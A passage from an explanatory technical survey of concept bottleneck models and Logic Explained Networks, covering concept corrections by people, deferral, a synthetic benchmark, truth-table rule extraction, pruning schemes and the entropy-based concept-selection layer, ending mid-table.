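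They also tried the method on text, where three doctoral students labelled the concepts for a small number of misclassified items. One restaurant review praised the food but complained about loud music, and the model predicted five stars instead of four. The model had wrongly detected the concept "Customer Expectations", which the trees put in the first set to check. Correcting that set fixed the rating, which none of the other selection methods did.

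### Letting one correction update the others

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow leaves its score for "yellow crown" unchanged. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the encoder predict how concepts vary together. For each image it outputs a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which together define a multivariate normal distribution. When a person fixes the logits of the concepts in S at η′, the means of the remaining concepts R become

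μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S).

For example, suppose a model predicts two concepts, "mainly yellow" with mean logit −1 and "yellow crown" with mean logit −0.5, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a person says the bird is mainly yellow, the method raises that logit as far as a 99 percent confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations when one concept is corrected. The mean logit for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 to 1.56, which corresponds to an increase in probability from 38 to 83 percent.

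The confidence region replaces the percentile method, which would do more damage here. If the encoder predicted a logit of 4 for "mainly yellow" and the percentile value was 3, a person's confirmation would lower the logit from 4 to 3 and make a yellow crown less likely.

On birds and on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, this model gained more from the first few corrections than the alternatives, and it was no less accurate before any corrections. An earlier design, which predicts the concepts one after another, took 15 times as long as an ordinary model to evaluate. The covariance matrix is large, with 12,544 entries per image for 112 concepts. Park avoids this matrix by using K hidden classes and treating the concepts as independent within each class. Learning that a bird has a black crown raises the probability of the classes in which black crowns are common, which in turn raises the probability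 of a black throat. Each revealed concept requires only about K operations. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea to variables that hold information missing from the concept list, so that a correction updates these as well.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small network, trained on simulated sequences of corrections. The network takes the partly corrected list of concepts and revises the scores that the person has not corrected. On the birds, the model reached its highest accuracy, 93.9 percent, after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On AwA2's animals, it reached 98 percent after 12 instead of 19. Much of the gain depends on using the revised scores to choose which concept to ask about next, so that the person is not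 asked about concepts that earlier answers already imply.

These two datasets suit the method unusually well. Both label concepts by species or kind of animal, so a few concept labels nearly determine the rest. The gain was small on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled one by one. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having only eight concepts, which are rather noisy. The CIFAR-10 result shows that shared labels aren't essential, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues used a machine to label each of those images individually. This kind of update will also spread a mistaken correction to related concepts.

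### When the person is wrong

Replacing a concept improves it only if the person is more accurate on it than the encoder. On the bird data, the original annotators match the voted labels about 82 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the encoders. By that measure, an annotator who overwrote every concept would make the concepts worse.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the model to defer some predictions to a person. Each concept predictor and the label predictor have an extra output that means "defer". The loss to minimise adds 1 for every mistake, whether the model or the person makes it, and a fixed penalty for every deferral. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the encoder has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a bill, so its expected loss is 0.30. Deferring to someone who is wrong 15 percent of the time has an expected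 loss of 0.25, so the model should defer. If she is wrong 25 percent of the time, the expected loss of deferring is 0.35 and the model should keep its own prediction. The model learns these error rates from examples of the person's past answers.

For the CUB bird images, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people whose mistakes about concepts follow the uncertainty that the dataset's annotators had recorded. Letting the model ask these simulated people about concepts was no better than letting it ask them only for the final answer. The comparison favours the second option because the simulated people never misidentified a species.

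Concepts that are hard for an encoder are often hard for people too, and rules that select uncertain concepts will tend to pick these. For a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, for example, the model selected five of the 112 concepts for a person to label. Grass partly covered the underparts, the back was barely visible and the bill was not clearly cone-shaped. The person also got some of the five wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species.

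### A benchmark with known rules

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the person, the model or the concept list. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses synthetic data. In the first task, pictures of cartoon robots are sorted into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", according to a known rule about body parts. An unconstrained network classifies 88 percent of them correctly.

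They compare three correctors: a perfect one, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80 percent of the time, and a language model that looks at the picture. They also compare three concept lists. The first contains exactly the concepts in the rule. The second contains the concepts an annotator would list after seeing a sample of robots. The third has the same names as the second, but its labels come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, using a version designed for automatic labels for the CLIP list.

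| Concept list | Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the rule | Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| From the rule | 80% expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| From the rule | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| From a sample | Perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| From a sample | 80% expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
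| From a sample | Language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | Perfect | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

With the right concepts, a fallible expert helps most by correcting just one. Further corrections presumably replace good predictions with worse ones. Like the expert, the language model was right about roughly 80 percent of the concepts, but over the first two lists it recovered only 11 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert recovered 42 percent. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, where it did no better than chance. The encoder was also guessing about knees, so that concept needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, their gains swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be.

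The list drawn from a sample fails for a different reason. It includes six foot shapes, but 40 percent of the test robots have shapes absent from the training data. All six foot concepts are correctly false for these robots, and the list has no concept for whether their feet are pointed or flat. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified 77 percent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the rest. Three more elaborate architectures, which pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, did not beat the unconstrained network on this list either.

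On the machine-labelled list, replacing predicted concepts with their true values made the model much less accurate. Rounding the model's own predictions to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the label predictor had been relying on leakage, the extra information in the unrounded scores.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a plausible expert constraint, that having knees must not count against the second type. The true weight is negative, so the constraint set it to zero. This raised accuracy without corrections, because the model stopped using a concept it could not predict reliably. But correcting every concept now added 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. After correction, the constrained model was therefore less accurate than the unconstrained one, which a developer would miss by checking only the uncorrected accuracy.

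The second task is to check Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The model answers only when it is confident enough to keep its accuracy at 99 percent, and leaves the other boards to a person, who can verify individual concepts instead of the whole board. On clear images, the concept bottleneck model handled 79.8 percent of boards by itself, compared with 2.6 percent for an unconstrained network. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of boards the model decides, minus the average share of concepts a person verifies. The work saved rose to 81.9 percent with up to three checks per deferred board, then fell to 74.5 percent when the person checked everything.

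On blurred images, each concept was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. With 27 independent concepts, an error rate of 1 percent per concept produces at least one error on 24 percent of boards, and a rate of 3 percent does so on 56 percent. The work saved without any checks fell to 58.8 percent, and checking up to three concepts per deferred board restored it only to 66.6 percent.

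## How a Logic Explained Network yields a rule

Correcting a concept changes the answer to one case at a time. It leaves open how the label predictor combines its concepts in general. A Logic Explained Network (LEN) is a label predictor trained so that a short logical formula can describe it. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) define it as a function

f: [0, 1]ᵏ → [0, 1]ʳ

that takes k concept scores and returns r scores, one for each class. Many ordinary networks fit this definition. A LEN differs from them in its training, which pushes each class to depend on few concepts, and in the procedure that turns the trained network into a formula.

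Every input and output of a LEN must be something that can be true or false. In *PyTorch, Explain!*, the paper on their software library for LENs, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) call this the framework's main limitation. The knee model from the earlier sections predicts the grade as a number, so a LEN would need a separate yes-or-no output for each grade.

### What a LEN can be used for

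If the data already consist of named properties, a LEN can classify them directly. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example ¬long petal ↔ iris setosa, from a well-known dataset of iris flowers. Petal length is a number, so it must be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before it can act as a concept. If rescaling maps the shortest petal in the data, at 1 centimetre, to 0 and the longest, at 7 centimetres, to 1, then rounding at 0.5 makes "long petal" mean "at least 4 centimetres", a cut-off that the rule does not show.

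When the inputs are photographs, a LEN can serve as the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model. LENs can also form a chain in which the classes of one are the concepts of the next. Suppose one LEN has learned a rule that identifies dune starlings by their wings and bills, and a second has learned that desert bird ↔ dune starling ∨ sandgrouse. Substituting the first rule into the second gives a rule that describes desert birds partly in terms of wings and bills.

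A LEN can also imitate a black box, a model whose workings nobody can read. The training procedure is the same, except that the black box's answers replace the correct labels. The resulting rule describes the LEN, and it describes the black box only to the extent that the two agree. If the black box identifies birds by the background and no concept covers the background, the LEN cannot copy that method.

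Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, used one image classifier's outputs as both concepts and classes. The classifier had 64 labels, some for objects such as "bird" and some for parts such as "beak". A second network learned to predict each object label from the other 63. The researchers left out the label being predicted because the easiest rule would otherwise have been bird ↔ bird. The extracted rules, such as bird ↔ beak ∧ ¬horn, describe which outputs occur together. The classifier does not compute "bird" from "beak", so overwriting the "beak" output would leave "bird" unchanged, as in the multi-task networks that Koh and colleagues considered.

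LENs can even group examples that have no labels. This requires a different training objective, which is easier to explain after the ordinary ones.

### From scores to a formula

The extraction procedure runs the trained network on a set of examples and works on one class at a time. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe it in detail:

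1. Round every concept score, and the network's score for the class, to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
2. Write the rounded concepts and the rounded answer for each example as one row of a table.
3. Delete the columns of the concepts that pruning has removed for this class.
4. For each row whose answer is 1, join the concepts with AND, putting NOT before those that are 0.
5. Join these ANDs with OR.
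6. Simplify the result.

Take four examples with two concepts each:

| Concept scores | Rounded | Network's rounded answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.8) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first two rows give (c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂). The two ANDs differ only in c₂, which is always true or false, so the formula reduces to c₁. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for shortening logical formulas, merges such terms systematically. If pruning during training has already removed c₂, its column disappears in step 3, the remaining rows are 1, 1, 0 and 0 with the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the formula is c₁ from the start.

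The "exclusive or" is different because it needs both concepts. In *PyTorch, Explain!*, Barbiero and colleagues train a small network with hidden layers of ten and four units on its four possible inputs, and their library returns

y ↔ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁).

The two ANDs differ in both concepts, so they cannot be merged. This is the rule for the dune starling from the first section, with x₁ as "black wing" and x₂ as "hooked bill". Suppose pruning had wrongly removed "hooked bill" from the table while the network still used it. The males would give the row "black wing = 1, answer 1" and the females "black wing = 0, answer 1". The extracted formula would be black wing ∨ ¬black wing, which is true of every bird.

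#### Why the table is only "empirical"

An ordinary truth table lists each combination of concepts once. The table in step 2 comes from data, so it repeats common combinations and lacks those that never occurred. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call it an empirical truth table.

The missing rows matter because the formula uses only the positive rows. It is false for any combination that nobody observed, whatever the network would output, unless a pruned column or a later simplification happens to cover that combination. If the examples included no female dune starlings, the rule would be black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill, which would exclude every female even if the network recognised them all.

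Rounding causes a separate problem because it can put different examples in the same row. Barbiero and colleagues give the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both become (0, 1). This is harmless if the network's output is the same for both. But suppose the output is yes for a bird with the scores (0.95, 0.05) and no for one with (0.55, 0.45). Both round to (1, 0), so an AND written for the first bird also covers the second, and no formula in these two concepts can match the network's output for both. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when different examples share a row. "Black wing" might become "partly black wing" and "fully black wing", which would need new labels.

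#### Leaving out rare cases

A class with many different positive rows produces a long formula. To shorten it, Barbiero and colleagues first count how many examples each AND covers, which they call its support. They start with the AND with the most support and add others in descending order as long as the rule's accuracy on held-out data improves.

Suppose the network classifies 60 birds as dune starlings: 40 with black wings and a straight bill, 18 with brown wings and a hooked bill, and 2 with black wings and a hooked bill. The last two are probably mistakes, and adding an AND for them would make the rule less accurate, so the procedure leaves it out. The shorter rule identifies starlings more accurately but describes the network slightly less accurately, because it rejects two birds that the network classifies as starlings.

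The AND from a single row is also a *local* explanation of one prediction. For a particular female, that explanation is ¬black wing ∧ hooked bill. The full formula is the *global* explanation of the class.

### Which way the arrow points

Extraction yields a formula φ that describes the network's rounded output. How φ relates to the true class depends on what the network learned, and so on the loss. Let y be 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, and let f be the network's score. The table gives the loss for a dune starling that scores only 0.3 and for a raven that scores 0.8:

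| Rule | Label in the LEN papers | Loss for one example | Starling at 0.3 | Raven at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| class → φ | IF | max(0, y − f) | 0.7 | 0 |
| φ → class | Only IF | max(0, f − y) | 0 | 0.8 |
| class ↔ φ | IFF | max(0, y − f) + max(0, f − y) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| class ↔ φ | IFF | −[y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f)] | 1.20 | 1.61 |

The first loss penalises the network only for missing a member of the class. Once every dune starling in the training data scores above 0.5, they all satisfy φ, so class → φ holds for them. Ravens may also satisfy φ without penalty. The second loss penalises the network only for including non-members, so φ may miss some dune starlings.

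The label "IF" reverses ordinary usage, so the arrow in the formula is a safer guide to a rule's meaning than the label. In the 2020 paper on image labels, Ciravegna and colleagues state that their IF rules give *necessary* conditions, and they read one as "man only if it is also classified as containing hand, body, head".

The first two losses each have a useless solution. A network that always outputs 1 has zero loss under the first, but its rule is only that every dune starling is a bird. A network that always outputs 0 has zero loss under the second. In the 2020 experiments, Ciravegna and colleagues prevented the first of these solutions by also training the explaining network on the ordinary labels.

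The third row of the table is the absolute difference between y and f, and the fourth is cross-entropy. The 2023 overview by Ciravegna and colleagues prints cross-entropy as a sum of y ln f, without the minus sign. Minimising that expression would drive the score of the correct class towards 0. A second term, (1 − y) ln(1 − f), is also necessary when each class has an independent yes-or-no output, since without it the network could output 1 for every class.

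The image experiments of 2020 show how the choice of loss affects the rules. For bicycles, the IF loss gave

bicycle → saddle ∨ handlebar,

which a motorbike satisfies as well. The two-way loss gave

bicycle ↔ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ handlebar) ∨ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ saddle).

The chainwheel, the toothed wheel that the pedals turn, distinguishes bicycles from motorbikes. "¬cow" doesn't belong in a definition of a bicycle, and presumably reflects which labels occurred together in the training pictures. The rule also fails as a definition because it requires the chainwheel to be visible, which excludes a photograph that shows only the front half of a bicycle.

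Pictures that show only part of an object are a reason to prefer one direction over the other. Barbiero and colleagues use the example (nose ∧ lips) → human for a picture of a face and (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human for someone seen from behind. The two combine into

(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human.

The formula implies the class, so a picture that shows only a hand is not a counterexample. It would be one if the class implied the formula.

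### Rules for groups that have no labels

Without labels there is no y to compare with f. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020), in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, instead train the network to divide the examples into groups by maximising

H(group) − H(group | example).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is largest when the groups are equally common, and the second is smallest when the network assigns each example to a group with certainty. The difference is the mutual information between examples and groups. With two groups of equal size and certain assignments, it is ln 2 − 0 ≈ 0.69. The difference is 0 if every example goes into the same group, because both terms are 0. It is also 0 if the network gives each example a 50 percent chance of belonging to either group, because both terms are ln 2.

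Extraction then works as before, but the rule describes what the members of a group have in common. The researchers applied the method to handwritten digits, with twelve concepts: the ten digits, "even" and "odd". One group had the rule nine ∧ ¬even. Another had the rule that a digit is either even or odd but not both. The network was not given this second rule but learned it from regularities in the labels.

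The learned rules can also improve the network that predicts the concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues alternated between learning rules and training this network, so that its predictions for unlabelled images came to fit the regularities found so far. With one labelled example per class, the share of images for which it predicted all twelve concepts correctly rose from 31.7 to 46.5 percent. With 100 per class, it rose from 84.5 to 86.7 percent.

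The method forms the groups automatically, so a person has to decide whether each one is of interest. A group may be "even digits" or merely "digits that are not six".

### Pruning every neuron

A rule can be short only if the network's output depends on few concepts. The output usually depends at least slightly on every concept unless training prevents it, so each kind of LEN includes a way to remove concepts, called pruning. Ciravegna and colleagues propose three kinds of LEN, which differ in what they prune. Barbiero and colleagues propose a fourth, based on entropy, which the next section covers.

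The ψ (psi) network prunes the inputs of every neuron. All its neurons use the sigmoid function, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1. Its loss includes an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives the less useful weights towards zero. The training procedure then removes the smallest incoming weight of each neuron, trains the network a little more to let it adjust, and repeats this until every neuron has q inputs. The 2023 overview suggests a value of q between 2 and 9.

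A neuron with two inputs has a truth table of four rows, and one with nine has 512. Each neuron can therefore have its own formula, and substituting the formulas into one another gives a rule for the whole network. The 2020 paper on image labels includes an example, shown here in part and with simpler names. Neuron h₁ receives the concepts c₁ and c₃, neuron h₂ receives c₂ and c₃, and the output neuron receives h₁ and h₂:

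| Inputs | h₁ from (c₁, c₃) | h₂ from (c₂, c₃) | Output from (h₁, h₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 → 0 | 0.0 → 0 | 0.8 → 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 0.0 → 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0 → 0 | 0.6 → 1 | 1.0 → 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 → 0 | 1.0 → 1 | 0.4 → 0 |

The columns give h₁ = ¬c₁ ∧ c₃ and h₂ = c₂ ∨ c₃. The output is 1 exactly when h₂ is 0, so the network's rule is ¬(c₂ ∨ c₃), which is equivalent to ¬c₂ ∧ ¬c₃.

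Rounding at every neuron can make this rule wrong. An output neuron that computes σ(1.4 + 2.6h₁ − 4.4h₂) reproduces the last column of the table. When only c₃ is true, the table gives h₁ = 1.0 and h₂ = 0.8, and the output is σ(0.48) ≈ 0.62, which rounds to 1. The rule gives 0, because it requires c₃ to be false. The error comes from rounding h₂ up to 1, and more layers create more chances for such errors. The 2023 overview notes that extracting the rule from the network as a whole avoids the problem but leaves the hidden neurons unexplained.

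The other cost is accuracy. With q = 2 and one hidden layer, a class can depend on at most four concepts, and with two hidden layers on at most eight. A larger q gives the network more freedom but makes the rules harder to read. In the digit experiment, a network with six inputs per neuron produced this description of a group:

even ∧ ¬odd ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬nine ∧ (eight ∨ ¬eight).

The last part is always true, so simplification would remove it. The middle four parts follow from "even" for anyone who knows arithmetic, but a simplifier keeps all four because it treats "even" and "nine" as unrelated symbols. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero and colleagues write that the constraints on ψ networks reduce their accuracy so much that decision trees, which are also readable, are more attractive.

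### Pruning only the network's inputs

Hidden neurons need to be restricted only if each one must have its own formula. The μ network (mu) prunes only the weights between the concepts and the first hidden layer, so the later layers can be as large as necessary. A concept with no remaining weights cannot affect the answer. Extraction treats the network as a single function and builds one table from the remaining concepts.

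This keeps much more of the network's capacity than ψ pruning, but the hidden layers remain unreadable. The table can also become large, because m remaining concepts have 2ᵐ combinations, though in practice it contains only those that occur in the data.

When all classes share the first layer, they also share its concepts. If the rule for one bird species needs "hooked bill" and "black wing", and the rule for another needs "yellow crown" and "striped breast", the network has to keep all four concepts for both species. With 200 species, it may have to keep nearly every concept. Each species' table then has irrelevant columns, which split its examples over more rows and lengthen its formula. The entropy-based layer, described in the next section, solves this by giving each class its own first-layer weights.

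### A linear form for each example

The third network keeps its own weights and prunes a new simplified copy of itself for each example. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. For any input, each unit is therefore either active and passes its number on unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0.

With two hidden layers, the network computes

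h₁ = max(0, W₁c + b₁)
h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)
f(c) = σ(W₃h₂ + b₃).

For a particular c, let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in the first layer and a 0 for each inactive one, and let D₂ be the same for the second layer. Multiplying by these matrices has the same effect as the maximum:

h₁ = D₁(W₁c + b₁)
h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂).

Substituting the first line into the second, and the result into f, gives

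f(c) = σ(Ŵc + b̂),

where

Ŵ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
b̂ = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

For this input, the network is exactly a linear model with one weight per concept, followed by a sigmoid. The same weights apply to every other input that activates the same units. Adding layers only adds factors to the products used to compute these weights.

A small network for the dune starling shows how the weights change from one bird to another. Let c₁ be "black wing", c₂ "hooked bill" and c₃ "grey legs", and let the network have one hidden layer with two units, u and v:

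u = max(0, c₁ − c₂ + 0.1c₃)
v = max(0, c₂ − c₁)
f = σ(10u + 10v − 5).

| Bird with grey legs | Active unit | Weights for (c₁, c₂, c₃) | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| male (1, 0, 1) | u | (10, −10, 1) | σ(6) ≈ 1.00 |
| female (0, 1, 1) | v | (−10, 10, 0) | σ(5) ≈ 0.99 |

Pruning removes the small weight of "grey legs" for the male, and rounding the two remaining concepts gives black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill. The same steps for the female give ¬black wing ∧ hooked bill. Joining the two local explanations with OR gives the full rule. No single linear model could represent this rule, because "black wing" counts towards the class for males and against it for females.

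Pruning affects only the copy used for the explanation, so the network keeps its full accuracy. But the list of relevant concepts can differ from one example to the next, and the global rule may become a long collection of unrelated cases. Ciravegna and colleagues add a mild L1 penalty to encourage the network to treat similar examples alike. The explanation also omits small weights that the network still uses, several of which together could change its answer.

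A linear form that is exact for one input can still be a poor guide to what the answer depends on. Consider

f = σ(5 − 20 · max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1.5)),

which answers yes unless both concepts are present. For the input (1, 0), the hidden unit is inactive, both weights are 0 and the network computes σ(5), so neither concept appears relevant. Yet changing c₂ to 1 would activate the unit and lower the answer to σ(−5), a confident no. The absence of c₂ is the reason for the yes, and the local weights do not reveal it. A truth table that includes both inputs would.

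### How far the rules are first-order logic

The papers on LENs call their rules first-order logic. *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic* (2020) describes first-order logic as the AND, OR and NOT of propositional logic plus two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). First-order logic also allows predicates that relate several things, such as Larger(a, b).

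LENs use a small part of this. In the paper on learning constraints, Ciravegna and colleagues first extract a formula in ordinary true-or-false variables. They then replace each variable with a predicate whose truth the network computes for an input x, and put "for all x" in front. The rule for male dune starlings becomes

∀x: BlackWing(x) ∧ ¬HookedBill(x) → DuneStarling(x).

This is a first-order formula, so the name is correct, but it has one variable and every predicate applies to that variable alone. For any particular bird, it reduces to a propositional formula. The quantifier adds that the same formula applies to every bird.

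The missing part is the ability to express relations. One of the attributes in the CUB bird dataset is "bill longer than head", which compares two parts of the body. In a LEN it is one yes-or-no property like any other. Given "bill longer than head" and "head longer than leg", no LEN rule can conclude that the bill is longer than the leg, because the three statements are separate symbols with no internal structure. *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic* considers a task that involves relations from the start, which is to find sentences in a legal contract that describe communication between two parties. A first-order rule for one kind of case could be

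∃a ∃b: Party(a) ∧ Party(b) ∧ Notifies(a, b).

A LEN would need a ready-made concept such as "one party notifies another", and the concept encoder would have to identify the relation in a way the reader can't see. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) takes this approach with graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them. The method learns concepts from graphs and uses an entropy-based LEN to combine them as true-or-false values.

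The "for all" in that paper's statement of a LEN rule ranges over a set of rounded concept lists, which may not include every possible list. If these are the lists in the empirical truth table, the rule summarises a finite number of checks, and applying it to all birds assumes that it also holds for unseen combinations of concepts.

The restricted form makes the rules easy to compare. A program can check whether two rules contradict each other or mean the same thing by trying every combination of true and false values for the concepts they mention, which is 1,024 combinations for ten concepts. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle such questions for all formulas of first-order logic.

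## How a network selects the concepts in its rule

If a network doesn't select among its concepts, every concept gets a column in the truth table and a place in the rule. With the 112 concepts of the bird dataset, the AND for one photograph would have 112 parts, and two photographs that differ in a single rounded concept would each need their own AND. Ciravegna and colleagues write that a rule can become unreadable because it has too many concepts or because the table has too many different rows. Barbiero and colleagues say that a layperson can handle at most about nine terms, a figure they take from psychological studies of short-term memory. In the malware experiments of *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024), the "raw" rules predicted best, but they were so complex that people could not follow what the model was doing.

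The network has to learn during training to use only a few of the concepts. If all but a few columns were deleted from the table after training, the network would still use the deleted concepts. This can make the rule useless, as happened to the dune starling's rule without "hooked bill".

### The entropy-based layer

Barbiero and colleagues build the selection into the first layer of the network. Each class has its own copy of this layer, with its own weights. For the birds, they use 108 concepts, 200 species and ten neurons per copy, which makes 216,000 weights. For one class, the layer works as follows:

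1. It measures how strongly each concept connects to the neurons. If W_j is the list of weights leaving concept j, its L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values: γ_j = ‖W_j‖₁.
2. A softmax turns the norms into shares that add up to 1: α_j = e^(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l e^(γ_l/τ). The user chooses the *temperature* τ, which must be positive. One concept's share can grow only if others shrink, so the concepts compete.
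3. Dividing by the largest share gives the top concept a value of exactly 1: α̃_j = α_j / max_u α_u. With many concepts the shares can be close to zero, and this step avoids the numerical errors that such small values cause.
4. The layer multiplies each concept score by its rescaled share, c̃_j = α̃_j c_j, and passes the result to its neurons, which compute h = Wc̃ + b. A concept whose share is near zero hardly affects them.
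5. For the truth table, the procedure keeps concept j if α̃_j is at least 0.5 and deletes its column otherwise.

These steps alone give the network no reason to concentrate on a few concepts. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the entropy of the shares, added up over the classes i:

loss = L(f, y) + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j ln α_j.

L is the ordinary loss on the answers. H is 0 when one concept has the entire share, and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k concepts have equal shares. The weight λ sets how much accuracy is traded for a more concentrated choice of concepts.

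### What the temperature changes

Suppose that three concepts have norms of 3, 1 and 0.5 for some class. The table shows what the layer makes of them at two temperatures:

| Concept | Norm | Share, τ = 1 | Rescaled, τ = 1 | Share, τ = 5 | Rescaled, τ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black wing | 3 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| hooked bill | 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| grey legs | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

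At τ = 1, only "black wing" passes the 0.5 threshold, so it is the only concept the rule can include. At τ = 5, all three concepts pass with the same weights. The entropy rises from 0.59 to 1.07, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Steps 2 and 3 together give α̃_j = e^((γ_j − γ_max)/τ), so a concept survives the cut if its norm is within τ ln 2 (about 0.69τ) of the largest. In the example, the rule has one concept when τ is below 2.9, two when it is between 2.9 and 3.6, and three when it is higher. The user's choice of τ also affects the rule's length, so a short rule is not enough to show that the class depends on few concepts.

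The weights adapt to the temperature during training. The shares depend only on γ/τ, so doubling every norm has the same effect on them as halving τ, and a network can partly offset a high temperature by learning larger weights. Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on V-Dem, a dataset about the political systems of 202 countries, with τ at 4, 5 and 6 and λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The average rule length varied between 1.6 and 3.3 terms, with no consistent trend, and they call the effects of these settings minor.

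The range of temperatures tested was narrow, though. In their main experiments they used τ = 5 for V-Dem and handwritten digits, but 0.7 for birds and intensive-care patients. At 0.7, a concept's norm has to be within 0.49 of the largest to be selected, while the tested temperatures allow a gap of 2.8 to 4.2. They chose the settings that made both the network and its rules most accurate, and did not consider the length of the rules.

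The digit task shows what can happen when the penalty is weak. The network had to decide whether a digit was even from ten concepts, one per digit, with λ at only 10⁻⁷. Its rule kept all ten concepts and had 50 terms, in five ANDs such as "two, and not zero, not one, not three ...". One of the best rules that Ciravegna and colleagues extracted from a μ network for the same task has five terms:

even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine.

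The two rules agree whenever exactly one digit concept is true. If the encoder detects no digit, the short rule classifies the image as even and the long one does not, so the extra terms have some use. For the birds, where λ was a thousand times larger, the number of concepts in a rule varies by species. The rule for the black-billed cuckoo has two, grey legs and a brown crown, while the rule for the least flycatcher has ten.

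#### Concepts just below the cut

A concept that step 5 deletes from the table still reaches the network in weakened form through step 4. Suppose the two largest norms are 3 and 2.2 and τ is 1. The second concept has a rescaled share of 0.45, so the rule omits it, but the network still receives nearly half of that concept's score. The concept's effective weight is 2.2 × 0.45 ≈ 1, a third of the first concept's. The entropy penalty makes such cases rarer by favouring shares that are far apart, but it does not rule them out.

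The μ network instead removes concepts from the network itself. Halfway through training, it drops every concept whose L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is less than half the largest, then trains the remaining weights further. The cut depends on the ratio of two norms instead of their difference, so there is no temperature to set.

### Why entropy and not an L1 penalty

The μ network relies on an L1 penalty to shrink the weights of unneeded concepts before removing those concepts. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the penalty does not shrink these weights enough. An L1 penalty measures the total size of the weights, whereas entropy measures how evenly that total is spread across the concepts. Dividing the norms 3, 1 and 0.5 by ten cuts the L1 penalty by 90 percent without removing any concept, and later layers can compensate for the smaller weights if the penalty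 does not also cover those layers. In an entropy-based layer, shrinking all the weights even makes concepts harder to remove. With norms of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 and τ = 1, the rescaled shares are 1, 0.82 and 0.78, and the layer keeps all three concepts.

Their evidence is an experiment with eight rows of data and four concepts. Class y is the "exclusive or" of x₁ and x₂, and class z is true when x₃ or x₄ is. They trained three networks for 18,000 passes through the data:

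| First layer | Penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | L1 | some connections disappear, but it is unclear which concepts matter for which class |
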